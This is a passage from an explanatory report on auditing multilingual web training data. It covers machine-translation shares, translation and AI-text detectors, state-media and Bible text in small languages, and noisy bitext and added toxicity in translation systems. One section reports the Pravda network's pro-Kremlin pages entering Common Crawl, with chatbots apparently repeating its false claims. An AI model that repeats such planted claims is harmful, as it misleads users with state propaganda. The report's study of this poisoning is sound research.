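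The machine-translated share of a language's web text is the share of its sentences that have a translation multiplied by the share of those translations that a machine made. If 60 percent of sentences had a translation and machines had made 80 percent of those translations, the result would be 48 percent. Thompson and colleagues could compute the first number for only 54 languages, because the makers of CCMatrix had not published sentence totals for the 36 smallest. Nobody has measured the second number for any language in the study.

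"A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated" says that machine translation makes up "a large fraction" of the web in lower-resource languages. This seems likely for languages that MT systems supported at the time, but the data don't support the stronger claim that it makes up most of the web in those languages. The paper also warns against extending the result to languages without MT support. The crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, and the last was almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, so the estimate cannot describe the web of 2026.

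### The advice articles

For studying values, the topics matter more than the quality scores. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 random English sentences into 20 topics. "Conversation and opinion" made up 22.5 percent of the sentences that appeared in two languages and 40.1 percent of those that appeared in eight or more. Over the same range, law and government fell from 7.2 to 4.8 percent, news from 12.2 to 9.5 percent, and business, industry and finance from 10.6 to 6.6 percent.

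Some of this rise may come from the labelling. "Conversation and opinion" was a very broad category. Under the guidelines, it included a line from a story about a warrior's faith in his own abilities. Sentences in large groups are shorter, and a short sentence without context is more likely to be put in such a broad category.

Thompson and colleagues therefore searched the web for 100 of the highly parallel "conversation and opinion" sentences, typically five to ten words long. The vast majority came from the low-quality advice articles described earlier, whose topics also include being careful with one's choices and deciding to be happy. Because the English versions showed no signs of translation, the researchers inferred that the articles were originally written in English. The advertising motive is their guess, but a reasonable one, because there is little other apparent reason to translate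 tips for new boat owners into dozens of languages.

An article about deciding to be happy presumably treats happiness as something a person chooses alone. A Swahili model trained on thousands of such pages might reproduce that assumption, but this is only a hypothesis. The linguists labelled only English sentences, and they recorded topics, not what the writers approved of. Nobody has counted how many of these articles exist in Swahili or any other under-resourced language.

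Religion's share rose from 3.4 to 5.4 percent, but the researchers did not trace the sources of the religious text. People may well have translated much of it, which would make it an exception to the rule that text appearing in many languages was translated by machine.

### Recognising translation from the text

Detectors that work on the text alone look for translationese. Human and machine translations tend to be simpler and more explicit than native writing, and they carry over habits of the source language. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) found that small models trained on machine-translated text predicted native text less well. The paper also reviews earlier work on detection, in which simple classifiers told translated from native text better than professional translators did. The classifiers used clues such as pronouns and function words (words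 like "of" and "the"), and could often identify the source language from them too.

*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes classifiers that detect translated text in five languages, including Pashto. The German classifier reached 99.79 percent accuracy. The researchers trained the classifiers only on human translations so that they would not learn the habits of one MT system. Such a classifier should flag a careful human translation as readily as the output of a translation plug-in. It therefore helps an auditor check whether a page's ideas came from elsewhere, but not whether a machine translated it.

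Translated text is much easier to detect in whole documents than in short segments. In *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026), classifiers scored an F1 of about 60 percent on short segments, where guessing gives 50, and between 74 and 84 percent on whole documents. Classifiers built on text embeddings exceeded 96 percent accuracy on documents, though they may pick up signals unrelated to translationese, such as topic. This is a risk for a value audit. If a classifier has learned to associate boats and office careers with translation, an audit that uses it will report that translated text is about those topics, even if the pattern comes from the classifier.

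*Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) reports the most useful test for small languages. It paired human translations into Swahili and Afrikaans with machine translations of the same English sentences, so detectors could not use topic to tell them apart. The detectors saw only the translation. Some were general language models given an instruction but no extra training. The others, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, are smaller multilingual models trained on 3,000 examples per language from FLORES+, a standard translation test set. None of the detectors had trained on SMOL, a more conversational collection.

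The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of human translations and the percentage of machine translations that a detector identifies correctly, so random guessing would score about 50.

| Detector | Swahili, FLORES+ | Swahili, SMOL | Afrikaans, FLORES+ | Afrikaans, SMOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, untrained | 45–52 | 59–62 | 51–57 | 52–57 |
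| mDeBERTa, single sentences | 66 | 59 | 67 | 67 |
| mDeBERTa, passages of up to 300 tokens | 73 | 62 | 97 | 94 |
| XLM-R, single sentences | 64 | 55 | 64 | 75 |
| XLM-R, passages of up to 300 tokens | 75 | 84 | 87 | 80 |

Asking a language model whether a text is machine-translated was close to useless in these tests. On the Swahili FLORES+ sentences, GPT-5 flagged only 14 percent of the machine translations but 25 percent of the human ones. Newer models may do better.

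The trained detectors are better, especially on passages, but a score of 75 is less useful than it sounds. Suppose 20 percent of the passages in a corpus are machine-translated, and a detector correctly classifies 75 percent of the translated passages and 75 percent of the human ones. It will correctly flag 15 percent of the corpus and wrongly flag another 20 percent. More than half of the flagged passages are then human work, and deleting them all would remove a quarter of a small language's human text.

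Even these scores are probably optimistic. In Swahili and Afrikaans, the test translations came from the same four open systems as the training examples. In English and Spanish, Yemanberhan and colleagues also tested the detectors on translations by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had supplied no training examples, and the share caught fell by 6 to 12 percentage points. The Swahili and Afrikaans tests also contained only two kinds of translation and no native text, so they don't measure how often a detector would mislabel native text as machine translation.

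Some detectors miss more machine translations when the output is fluent. Given six labelled examples, the prompted language models flagged about 45 percent of the worst translations but only 15 to 17 percent of the best. On passages, mDeBERTa's detection rate fell from 88 percent for the worst translations to 55 percent for the best, while XLM-R's stayed between 80 and 83 percent, so not every detector has this weakness. Those that do mostly find old, clumsy translations. The fluent ones they miss could matter more for a study of values, because they are likely to convey the original writer's judgements intact.

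### Signals from the page and the site

A page's code and address often give better evidence of machine translation than its sentences do. Translation plug-ins leave recognisable code, and addresses may contain words of the source language, as in the Slovak case. These clues don't depend on the language of the text, so they work as well in Oromo as in French. They are missing when somebody translates an article with a chatbot and pastes it into an ordinary page, or when a corpus keeps only the text. An auditor should ask for the addresses and, if possible, the original pages.

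Reading site by site is slower but finds more kinds of machine-made text. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik et al., 2026) describes CLASSLA-web, a set of corpora for South Slavic languages such as Slovenian and Macedonian. Reviewers looked at the 250 sites that contributed the most text and rejected those with mostly machine-translated, machine-generated or badly encoded pages. This removed 1 percent of the texts from the 2021 and 2022 crawls and 15 percent from the 2024 crawl.

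Part of that jump may be due to a change in the reviewing, since the first round covered only Slovenian and Croatian and the second covered more languages. The figures also don't separate translation from other machine-generated text, and the researchers attribute the rise to text-generation tools in general. The reviewers didn't read sites outside the top 250, so the true share could well be higher than 15 percent.

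### Detectors of language-model text

Detectors of AI writing test whether a language model wrote a page, not whether the page was translated. The difference matters because a translated page carries the original writer's views, while a page written by a language model carries the model's. The two categories overlap because people now translate with language models, and a detector may or may not flag those translations. *CEAID* (2025), a benchmark for Central European languages, cites an earlier test in which researchers machine-translated human writing from seven languages, including Bosnian and Latvian, into English. Detectors wrongly flagged those translations as AI writing more often than they flagged texts people wrote in English.

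Such detectors miss many machine-written texts outside English. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested several on a benchmark of non-English texts. The best open detector caught 36 percent of the machine-written texts, another caught 15 percent, and a commercial one caught 71 percent. Those texts came from models from around 2023, and the benchmark covers mostly large languages such as Chinese and German. More than half of the non-English pages in the study's web sample are in languages for which the researchers had no validation data.

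False alarms could mislead an audit of a small language because they are more common on pages that mix languages. On pages from before 2022, when language models wrote very little of the web, the best open detector flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages but 28.5 percent of those mixing English with another language. The false alarms clustered by site, so site templates seem to have triggered them. A Shona news site might therefore look machine-written just because its menus are in English.

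### How much there is now

Recent estimates measure different things, and few of them are about translation alone:

| Language | Quantity | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Slavic languages | Texts from rejected sites among the 250 largest | 2024 | 15% | Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues |
| Czech | Texts that readers found unnatural, including obvious machine translation | Crawls up to 2025 | 24–30% | Oepen and colleagues |
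| Yoruba | The same | Crawls up to 2025 | 0–5% | Oepen and colleagues |
| English only | Pages with text that a language model wrote or edited | August 2026 | 32.8% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English with another language | The same | August 2026 | 20.2% | Visokay and colleagues |
| All other languages together | The same | August 2026 | 17.0% | Visokay and colleagues |

The Yoruba figure could be low even if much of the text is machine-translated, because readers marked only "very obvious" cases, along with word lists and boilerplate, and missed fluent translations. The Czech range is hardly more reliable, since its two annotators disagreed widely.

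*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* uses a classifier that labeled 3.3 percent of English documents as machine-translated. Across all labels, the classifier's F1 was 77 percent in the five languages it was trained on and 66 percent in eleven others, but the paper gives no separate score for the machine-translation label. None of these sources reports the share of machine-translated text in any under-resourced language.

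The 17.0 percent for all non-English pages is an average over very different languages, and it depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If a detector flags a share *q* of all pages, catches a share *s* of the machine-made ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the human ones, the true share is

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate model built on the same idea. In an invented example, suppose a detector flags 7 percent of the pages in some language, and *f*, the share of human-written pages it wrongly flags, is 1 percent. If the detector catches 36.3 percent of machine-written pages, as the best open one did on the benchmark, the true share of machine-written pages is 17 percent. If it catches only 15 percent in this language, the true share is 43 percent.

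An auditor who needs a figure for one language must therefore measure the error rates in that language. Visokay and colleagues estimated false alarms from pages older than the technology, and the same method could work for translation. In pages crawled before the popular online services supported a language, nearly every flag for machine translation should be a false alarm. This works only for languages that the services added after Common Crawl began in 2008. To estimate how much a detector catches, the auditor can translate a few hundred English pages with several systems, including a current one, and count how many the detector flags.

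## Identifying whose views the text carries

A page can be fluent native text and still express the views of very few people, because its publisher may be a government, a church or an influence campaign. The quickest way to identify the publisher is to compare each page's web address with a list of known publishers. This requires no knowledge of the language and covers the whole corpus, whereas a person could read only a sample.

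### Matching addresses to publishers

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, did this for state media, the news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They took their list from State Media Monitor, a database that rates such outlets every year. The ratings depend on who funds an outlet, who owns and governs it, and how freely its editors work (Dragomir, *A Typology*, 2022). Li and colleagues merged the three least free of the seven rating levels into "controlled" and the other four into "independent", so Russia's RT counts as controlled and the BBC as independent.

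The database names broadcasters and newspapers but doesn't consistently give their web addresses. The researchers had a language model suggest an address for each outlet, checked each one by hand and looked up the right address when it was wrong. This gave them 1,183 addresses in 173 countries. They then extracted every matching page from FineWeb-2 and from FineWeb, its English counterpart, keeping only countries with more than 10,000 pages and languages with more than 100,000 pages from any source. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, holds 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

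About half of these are repeats, because crawlers often collect the same article many times. Keeping one copy per address leaves 58 million. The larger number is better for studying what a model has learned, since FineWeb contains the repeats too.

Matching by address misses outlets that have changed address and state-media stories that other sites reprint. There could be many such reprints. CSMaP's *State media control influences large language models* compared the wording of documents instead, and found that state-media text can shape a model's answers. In CulturaX, 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents matched scripted news or articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. The addresses on Li and colleagues' list account for only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2. The corpora and the lists differ, so the gap doesn't measure reprinting alone, but an auditor who has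 the text of suspect articles should search for that text as well.

### How much comes from state media

State media supply about 0.2 percent of the English pages in the 2025 crawls, but their share is dozens of times larger in several under-resourced languages. The last column below is the share of all pages multiplied by the controlled part.

| Language | Pages in the corpus | Share from state media | Controlled part | Independent part | Part without a label | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
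|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% | 0% | 41.5% | 10.4% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% | 0% | 37.2% | 5.2% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% | 1.6% | 38.5% | 4.7% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 1.59 million | 6.8% | 85.1% | 14.9% | 0% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| English, last 2025 crawl | 197 million | 0.2% | 93.1% | 5.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

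For Uyghur, the calculation is

$$0.178 \times 0.585 = 0.104$$

so controlled outlets published 10.4 percent of the pages, or about 17,300 of the 166,000. Some of the outlets without a label may also be controlled, which means the true figure could be anywhere from 10.4 to 17.8 percent. For Hausa, the calculation is

$$0.070 \times 0.027 = 0.0019$$

or about 0.2 percent, which comes to some 1,100 pages. Hausa and Turkmen look alike if one compares only how much of their text comes from state media, but controlled outlets have about 27 times the share in Turkmen.

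However, an independent outlet isn't necessarily a local one. Most Hausa speakers live in Nigeria and Niger. Nigeria's state media supplied only 323 non-English pages, all from controlled outlets, and Niger had too few pages to be included. The roughly 39,000 Hausa pages from independent outlets therefore came almost entirely from other countries, most likely from European public broadcasters with Hausa services. Their editors may be free of government orders but still choose subjects and make assumptions as journalists in London or Bonn would.

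Many state-media pages have no obvious political content. The sample articles that Li and colleagues print include one from Azerbaijan's state news agency about how bees make honey, and one about an Afrobeats singer's new album. The 10.4 percent for Uyghur is a share of publishers, and the share of pages that express a government's view is probably smaller.

### Which government stands behind a figure

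The word "controlled" doesn't show which government controls an outlet. An auditor can sometimes work out part of the answer by comparing page totals by language with page totals by country. The table implies about 92,000 controlled pages in Khmer. Cambodian outlets supplied only 82,000 pages in all languages other than English, so at least about 10,000 of the Khmer pages must come from other governments. Similarly, there are about 12,400 controlled pages in Turkmen, but Turkmenistan supplied fewer than 10,000.

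It is harder to identify whose views Uyghur text carries. The U.S. Agency for Global Media runs Voice of America and funds Radio Free Asia, which publishes uncensored Uyghur-language news on topics China often censors (Defense One, 2025). State Media Monitor rated the agency as independent from 2022 to 2024 and as controlled from 2025, citing the Trump administration's direct takeover (State Media Monitor, 2025). Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, but FineWeb-2 ends in 2024, so every American page in it that they count as controlled dates from before the takeover.

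The 58.5 percent for Uyghur might therefore be mostly Chinese state media, mostly an American-funded service that reports what China censors, or any mixture of the two. The two sources would probably shift a model's output about the Chinese government in opposite directions. The published totals don't show the proportions, because China supplied 419,000 pages in languages other than English and the United States 208,000, and either number is large enough to account for all the Uyghur pages. (The address listed for Radio Free Asia is for its English section, but a match on the domain should also have picked up its Uyghur pages.) WorldStateMedia includes the address of each article, so readers can count how many Uyghur pages came from each source.

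The ratings also keep changing. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025), a profile updated in October 2026, limits the "controlled" rating to the federal broadcasters and says that Radio Free Asia and the other funded networks need individual assessments. Six European public broadcasters, including Czech Radio, moved up in the 2026 ratings, according to State Media Monitor's *The World's State and Public Media Database*.

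The year of the ratings can change a finding considerably. The controlled share of English state-media pages rises from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025 under the 2025 ratings, but from 33 to 82 percent under the 2022 ratings. Li and colleagues attribute the steep rise after 2024 mainly to independent publishers that blocked crawlers, so it doesn't show that governments began publishing more. Readers need the country and year of the rating to interpret such a figure.

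### A test on territorial disputes

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model reads state media while answering, using retrieval-augmented generation. They asked four models from 2024 which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using 720 questions in the languages of the countries involved. In one arrangement, they paired each question only with articles from the country associated with its language, so a question in Russian came with articles from Russian outlets.

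The answers then differed most between languages, especially when the articles were in English and therefore aimed at foreigners. In two of the models, answers in the language of the country that controls the territory agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often as answers in the other claimants' languages. Supplying articles from all claimants at once made the answers more consistent but produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia.

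A language whose news comes mostly from one state resembles the first arrangement. The experiment found an effect on models that look up articles, but it didn't test models trained on the same articles. Newer models may also handle conflicting sources better.

### Scripture and missionary writing

WorldStateMedia leaves out most of the languages in FineWeb-2 because they have too few pages. In many of these languages, religious organisations supply much of the text. To identify their sites, Penedo and colleagues used a method similar to Li's, counting the documents from each domain in every small language, averaging the frequencies across languages and labelling the most common domains by hand. They marked 39 domains as Bible-related and four as belonging to Wikipedia or its sister projects. These 43 domains supply more than half of the documents in 1,320 combinations of language and script,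 where most of that text comes from the Bible sites.

"Bible-related" here covers more than scripture, as the list includes the Jehovah's Witnesses' jw.org, the website of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and several missionary sites. The full share of religious text may be higher, because the list probably misses sites that publish in only one or two languages and all its religious sites are Christian.

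Most of these 1,320 corpora are also tiny. At least 846 have a thousand documents or fewer, since only 474 of all 1,868 have more. The Bible's dominance in them doesn't extend to languages such as Swahili, which has 1.2 million documents.

The language identification software may exaggerate this dominance. Penedo and colleagues point out that the Bible was often the only clean text available for training it. Software trained only on scripture in a given language may recognise a verse more readily than a joke or a football report, and the pages it fails to recognise are left out of the corpus.

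Bitext has the same problem. One Bible corpus covers more than 1,600 languages and is the only parallel text for several of them, according to *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages* (2024). *Modeling the Sacred* (2024) examined 88 language-technology papers found by searching for the Bible. Machine translation was the most common application, with 20 papers.

More than 90 percent of people in Guinea-Bissau use Guinea-Bissau Creole, also called Kiriol, but Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025), in *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, found almost nothing in digital form except religious texts and dictionaries. Of the 38,578 parallel sentences they collected, 96 percent are from religious sources, with 29,876 Bible verses and 7,099 sentences from the Jehovah's Witnesses. The other 1,603 come from a dictionary.

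The Jehovah's Witnesses' texts may matter more to a study of values than their number suggests. They use more informal language than the Bible and discuss money, relationships and technology. A religious magazine article on relationships is likely to tell readers how to behave now, whereas an Old Testament genealogy contains little that a model could learn to approve or condemn. JW300, the Jehovah's Witnesses bitext collection with the faulty language codes, is probably similar.

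### What religious text does to outputs

The best-documented effect is on translation quality. When Rowe and colleagues trained translation systems only on the Bible and the *Watchtower* magazine, the systems averaged 4.23 BLEU on everyday sentences from the dictionary, which is close to useless. Adding 300 to 600 dictionary sentences, in some runs repeated several times, raised the score by 4.0 to 6.7 points. A native speaker who rated small samples noticed hardly any difference, probably because both sets of translations were still poor. These results don't show whether the systems made everyday sentences more religious.

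In *Fixing Rogue Memorization in Many-to-One Multilingual Translators of Extremely-Low-Resource Languages*, Cavalin, Domingues and colleagues (2024) trained systems on Bible text to translate 39 Indigenous languages of Brazil into English. The systems memorised sentences from the training data and sometimes returned those instead of translating, so a user could enter an ordinary remark and get back scripture. Rephrasing the English side of the training data seemed to solve the problem.

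Two other tests found little religious wording in the output. For *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023), researchers trained speech recognition on readings of the New Testament. They listed words at least twice as common in those readings as on the web, then counted them in transcripts of Wikipedia articles read aloud in 51 languages. The words were only 0.7 percentage points more frequent than in transcripts by systems trained on Wikipedia readings. In Persian, the system wrongly produced the words for "Jesus" and "spirit" four times. But speech recognition leaves little room for views to appear in the output, since the speaker has already chosen the words.

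*On the Ethics and Linguistic Impacts of Using the Bible* (2026), a master's thesis, tested translation from Yucatec Maya into Spanish with training data ranging from no Bible text to only Bible text. More Bible text made the translations worse but hardly made the Spanish more biblical, except in one model trained only on a subset of the Bible data. The models had presumably already been trained on plenty of ordinary Spanish. Translation into Maya might turn out differently, because a model would have much less other text to draw on.

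All of these tests measured wording or translation quality. They wouldn't detect a model that avoided every biblical phrase but still judged a divorce more harshly in Kiriol than in Portuguese.

Some researchers have excluded religious text without waiting for such evidence. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) describes translators for Indigenous languages trained without any religious text, partly because missions were part of colonial history. Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, treat the choice as a dilemma because the Bible is also one of the few sources of training pairs. Excluding it can leave almost no data. The Kiriol corpus, for instance, would keep only its 1,603 dictionary sentences.

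### One political line in dozens of languages

Churches and state broadcasters mostly publish under their own names, but many sites in the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, have local-sounding names. The network republishes the same material for different countries. Its pages spread through machine translation, like the advice articles written for advertising revenue, but their purpose is political. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which introduces a language model whose developers excluded the network's sites from its training data.

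Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) explains that the Pravda network's sites produce no original reporting and instead pass on material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* reports that the network publishes in at least 46 languages, has a site dedicated to Estonia, and makes the tone more biased when it retells the material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the network targets more than eighty countries and regions and relies heavily on machine translation.

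If the 3.6 million articles were spread evenly over 46 languages, each language would get about 78,000, equal to 0.02 percent of the German pages in FineWeb-2 and 0.8 percent of the Estonian ones. The real distribution is surely uneven, and crawlers collect only some of the articles, but any given number of pages is about 50 times as large a share of the Estonian pages as of the German ones. The share would be far larger still in a language with as little text as Uyghur.

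Some of this material has reached the archives that developers use. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit that found the network's pages in Common Crawl, along with signs that language models had absorbed them. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time in its tests. It is disputed whether they do so because the pages were in their training data.

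Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, disputed that the network had manipulated the models. They found little evidence for it in a small audit and concluded that chatbots refer to such sites mainly where better sources are missing. Ridl, a website about Russian affairs, thinks the two studies' findings differ because of their methods. NewsGuard hasn't fully disclosed its approach, whereas Alyukov and colleagues put each question to each model four times on four computers in Manchester and Bern.

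Missing sources seem the more plausible explanation for answers that cite a web page. From the start, a fabricated story has little coverage except from those who spread it. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet* (2026) gives an example from a different Russian operation. Asked about the Ukrainian president's supposed cryptocurrency mining, a model from the French company Mistral supported the claim and cited an "investigation" by the outlet promoting it. Under-resourced languages also lack good sources on many ordinary subjects, so such networks might have more influence in those languages even if they never set out to manipulate a model.

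A list of web addresses can identify these sites only if somebody keeps it up to date. Even a current list will miss some of what they publish. The 2025 DFRLab report found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited the network's sites, which brings the network's claims into articles at a trusted address.

### Clean text that leans

The 2021 audit codes don't cover viewpoint, so much of this material would pass the audit. In the English articles that Li and colleagues compared, Russian outlets write that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets write that Russia "annexed" it. Both sentences would pass because they are natural and well formed, as would a carefully translated psalm. Quality filters might even increase the share of such text, since professional editors and Bible translators make fewer mistakes than most people who write online.

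The resulting shift can be as large as one caused by bad translation. In the earlier example, a translation system that reversed one approving sentence in ten moved approval from 50 to 45 percent. Suppose instead that no sentence contains an error, that 10.4 percent of the text comes from outlets that all disapprove, and that the rest is evenly divided. Approval is then

$$0.896 \times 0.5 = 0.448$$

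or 44.8 percent, almost the same as with the faulty translations. The 10.4 percent is the Uyghur figure, but the assumption that the outlets all agree is invented, and may well be false for Uyghur.

The calculation also assumes that state media have the same share of every subject. Their share is probably higher than average for pages about borders, minorities and national loyalty, and lower for pages about cooking. To measure their weight on one of these subjects, an auditor should count publishers only among the lines that express a judgement on it.

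## Checking what bad pairs teach a translation system

Whether a faulty pair in the bitext changes what a translation system writes depends largely on whether the same fault recurs.

### How a model learns from a pair

A translation model writes its output one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, using the source sentence *x* and the tokens it has already written. Training adjusts the model so that the target sentence *y* in each pair becomes more probable:

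$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

This procedure doesn't separate good pairs from bad ones. If the two sides of a pair are unrelated, the source doesn't help predict the target, so the model can improve only by relying on the preceding target words. Many such pairs make the model rely less on the source, and it increasingly tends to produce fluent sentences that omit or invent content. But if the same source text is repeatedly paired with the same wrong translation, the source predicts that translation well, and the model learns it as it would a correct one.

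Suppose that a neutral word for an unmarried woman occurs in 100 pairs, 60 of them wrong. If the 60 wrong pairs contain 60 different unrelated words, a model that has learned these frequencies gives the correct translation a probability of 40 percent and each wrong word 1 percent. If all 60 contain the same insult, the insult gets 60 percent. Translation systems usually output the wording they rate most probable, so the system gets the word right every time when the errors are scattered and uses the insult every time when the error is repeated. Real models also use context, but the example shows why an error rate alone is a poor guide to what a system will output. In an under-resourced language, the word may occur in only ten pairs, and six pages from one careless website would be enough to make the insult the most probable translation.

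### Pairs that state different facts

Mismatched pairs in mined data often aren't random. Kreutzer and colleagues found many pairs that look parallel but state different facts, such as the one about the British and Dutch prime ministers in the table of audit codes. Another pair matches 24 March 2018 in English with 14 November 2018 in Portuguese.

The mining method probably explains these bad pairs. When a sentence has no translation in the crawl, its nearest neighbour is often a sentence of the same form about somebody else. One such pair does little harm, but the same swap may well recur, because Dutch Wikipedia presumably covers Dutch politics more fully than British politics. A system could then learn to replace foreign people and institutions with local ones, or an imam with a bishop. Kreutzer and colleagues warned that such pairs might lead models to invent facts, but they didn't test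 this.

"Quality at a Glance" compares its audit with the performance of M2M-124, a translation system for 124 languages trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data. The comparison covers 21 languages and uses rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Property of a language's bitext | Correlation with BLEU, into English | Correlation with BLEU, from English |
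|---|---|---|
| Share of correct pairs | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Number of pairs | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Product of the two (the expected number of correct pairs) | 0.73 | 0.80 |

With only 21 languages, the 95 percent interval for the 0.44 runs from about 0 to 0.7, and the 0.32 could easily be due to chance. Translation from English is also the direction that produces large amounts of web text in under-resourced languages.

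Larger corpora tend to be cleaner too, which makes it hard to separate quality from size. In CCAligned and WikiMatrix, the correlation between the two is about 0.5. If it was also 0.5 among these 21 languages, the correlation between data quality and BLEU that remains after allowing for size is

$$\frac{0.44-0.66\times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1-0.66^2)(1-0.5^2)}}\approx 0.17$$

So clean data probably helps, but this comparison is weak evidence of how much.

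### Experiments with deliberate noise

Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) ran the classic experiment on this question in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*. They trained German–English systems on a clean corpus of about 83 million tokens per language, to which they added known types of noise in varying amounts. The system trained on the clean corpus alone scored 27.2 BLEU.

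| Added pairs | BLEU with 5% added | With 20% added | With 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly shuffled partners | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| French in place of English on the target side | 26.7 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| The German source copied to the target side | 17.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Raw web-mined text | 27.4 | 24.7 | 17.3 |

Shuffled pairs contain no rule to learn, and even adding as many of them as good pairs lowered the score by only 1.9 points. When copied sentences, which do contain a very simple rule, made up a sixth of the training data (the 20 percent column), 60 percent of the system's output sentences were exact copies of the source.

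Those systems were recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced, and developers now use language identification to remove most copied sentences. Random shuffling also imitates mining errors poorly. *How to Learn in a Noisy World?* (2024) describes a more realistic method, which pairs each sentence with a wrong translation that shares words with the correct one and is similar in length. The method then uses LASER or a translation-quality model to control how close the paired sentences are in meaning, so that they partly overlap, as in the example of the two prime ministers.

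Some newer methods improve a system without any pairs. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) had NLLB models translate English into another language and back, and rewarded them when the result resembled the original. In the smaller of two models, this raised the chrF++ score for translation into Wolof from 20.7 to 24.0 and into Dyula from 18.0 to 22.5. This score measures overlap with a human translation in short sequences of characters and words.

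This reward should discourage random errors, because translating the text back rarely recovers the original wording. It would miss consistent errors. For example, a system would earn a perfect reward if it translated "unmarried woman" as an insult and then translated the insult back as "unmarried woman".

### Insults that the source doesn't contain

Added toxicity is toxic language, such as an insult or slur, that appears in a translation but not in its source. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, measured it in a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB. They translated 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages and searched the output for words on NLLB's toxicity lists. The English sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", came from templates filled with nearly 600 descriptions of people, and none contained a listed word.

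Word lists flagged toxicity in an average of 0.36 percent of the translations. The rate was below 1 percent in all but 13 languages and above 2 percent in six, including Luo, Yoruba and Tok Pisin. The researchers excluded languages with rates above 5 percent because they considered those languages' word lists faulty, so the reported maximum of 5 percent reflects that cutoff. Native speakers confirmed toxicity in about 1 percent of all translations into Kinyarwanda and Basque, 0.4 percent into Spanish and 0.03 percent into Catalan.

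A standard quality test would have missed this. Across languages, added toxicity was almost uncorrelated with translation quality (−0.06). On FLORES-200, whose sentences come from Wikimedia sites, the speakers confirmed only four toxic translations into Kinyarwanda and none into Basque.

The errors also affected some groups more than others. Toxicity appeared in 1.5 percent of translations about sexual orientation, 0.7 percent about gender and sex, and 0.4 percent about ability. The word "queer" alone produced 374 toxic translations into Kinyarwanda. In three quarters of toxic translations, the toxic word corresponded to the description of the person.

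Both kinds of learning failure seem to contribute. *No Language Left Behind* uses a method that estimates how much each output word depends on the source. In one translation from Northern Kurdish, the word for "claw" became "penis", with a source contribution of 68 percent, which suggests that the system had learned a wrong rule. In one from Wolof, a sentence about biological clocks became one about "self-absorbed idiots", and the source contribution for "idiots" was only 35 percent, which suggests that the system made the phrase up. But the measure is a weak guide to individual sentences. Among words that corresponded to a description, Costa-jussà and colleagues found that 45.6 percent of the toxic ones and 54.8 percent of the harmless ones had contributions above their 40 percent threshold.

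The NLLB developers traced part of the problem to the training data. They read a sample of pairs containing potentially toxic words and found that many were misaligned, with the toxic word on one side only. They built a filter that removes a pair when the numbers of listed toxic words on its two sides differ by more than a set amount.

Their own test of the filter was inconclusive. For translation from English, the number of toxic items fell from 33 to 22 in Samoan, 9 to 6 in Southern Sotho, 1 to 0 in Umbundu and 138 to 136 in Twi, but rose from 14 to 22 in Venetian. The total fell only from 195 to 186, even though the filters removed about half of the training pairs. Other filters ran at the same time, so the change can't be attributed to this one alone.

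Costa-jussà and colleagues isolated the effect of the toxicity filter by training separate systems to translate from English into eight languages. The mild version of the filter removed sentence pairs whose counts of toxic terms differed by more than one, and the strict version removed pairs with any difference.

| Output language | Toxic translations, no filter | Mild filter | Strict filter | Quality (chrF), no filter | Quality (chrF), strict filter |
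|---|---|---|---|---|---|
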